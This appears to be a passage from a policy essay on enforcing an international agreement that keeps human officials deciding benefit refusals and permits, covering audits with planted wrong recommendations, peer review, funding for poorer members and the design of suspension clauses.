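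A common audit would address the suspicion that other members' officials sign recommendations without checking them. If the audit planted 400 wrong recommendations a year and each took three hours of an official's time, it would use 1,200 hours, or 48,000 euros at the rate assumed earlier. Preparing the files would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the millions spent on the officials. Governments are more likely to object to the embarrassment of a poor result than to the cost.

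Peer review is less demanding for governments than an audit, and they already accept it for bribery. Reviewers can make allowances for national law that an audit score does not reflect. But they may go easy on each other, since each will be reviewed in turn, and a bad report may have no consequences. Reviews have more effect when outsiders react to them. The IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average when the world's anti-money-laundering body put a country on its "grey list". Banks have a reason to avoid such a country, but nobody has a similar reason to avoid a country where officials read benefits cases too quickly.

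The two methods would work best together, with an independent national body running the audit and foreign reviewers asking about the results. If a member refused both, its partners would at least learn something from the refusal.

Poorer members might need money as well as scrutiny. Since 1991, the fund attached to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has paid for developing countries to convert their factories. Unlike factory conversions, officials' salaries recur every year. If a poorer country employed officials at 5 euros an hour, deciding the 40,000 refusals in the earlier example would cost 600,000 euros a year for as long as the agreement lasted. Donors tire of paying other countries' salaries, and the recipient might only use the money to replace its own spending. Paying for training, case systems and the audit would be easier to defend. But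 in a country with few trained officials, requiring them to decide cases could make people wait years for a benefit that software would have granted at once.

The hardest term to design is a suspension clause, which would let members stop complying if a major competitor left. Such a clause would reassure a cautious finance ministry and give the competitor a reason to stay. But it could also bring down the whole agreement after one departure, because each government that left would put the rest at a greater disadvantage. Suspending compliance would also take human decision-makers away from claimants who had nothing to do with the departure.

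Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party, but it excludes provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. Many lawyers apply the same reasoning to human rights treaties. If governments present a human decision as a right, they can hardly withdraw it because another state broke the treaty. An economic agreement about fair competition would be easier to suspend, but it would give claimants less to rely on in court.

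One compromise is to divide the agreement by type of decision. Members could suspend the rules for business permits and skilled-worker visas, where a rival's departure harms them, but keep officials deciding benefit refusals regardless of who leaves. Leaving should also take longer than the roughly three months that the Framework Convention allows. Two years' notice would give the other members time to bargain with a departing government, and perhaps change its mind, before it could dismiss its experienced officials.
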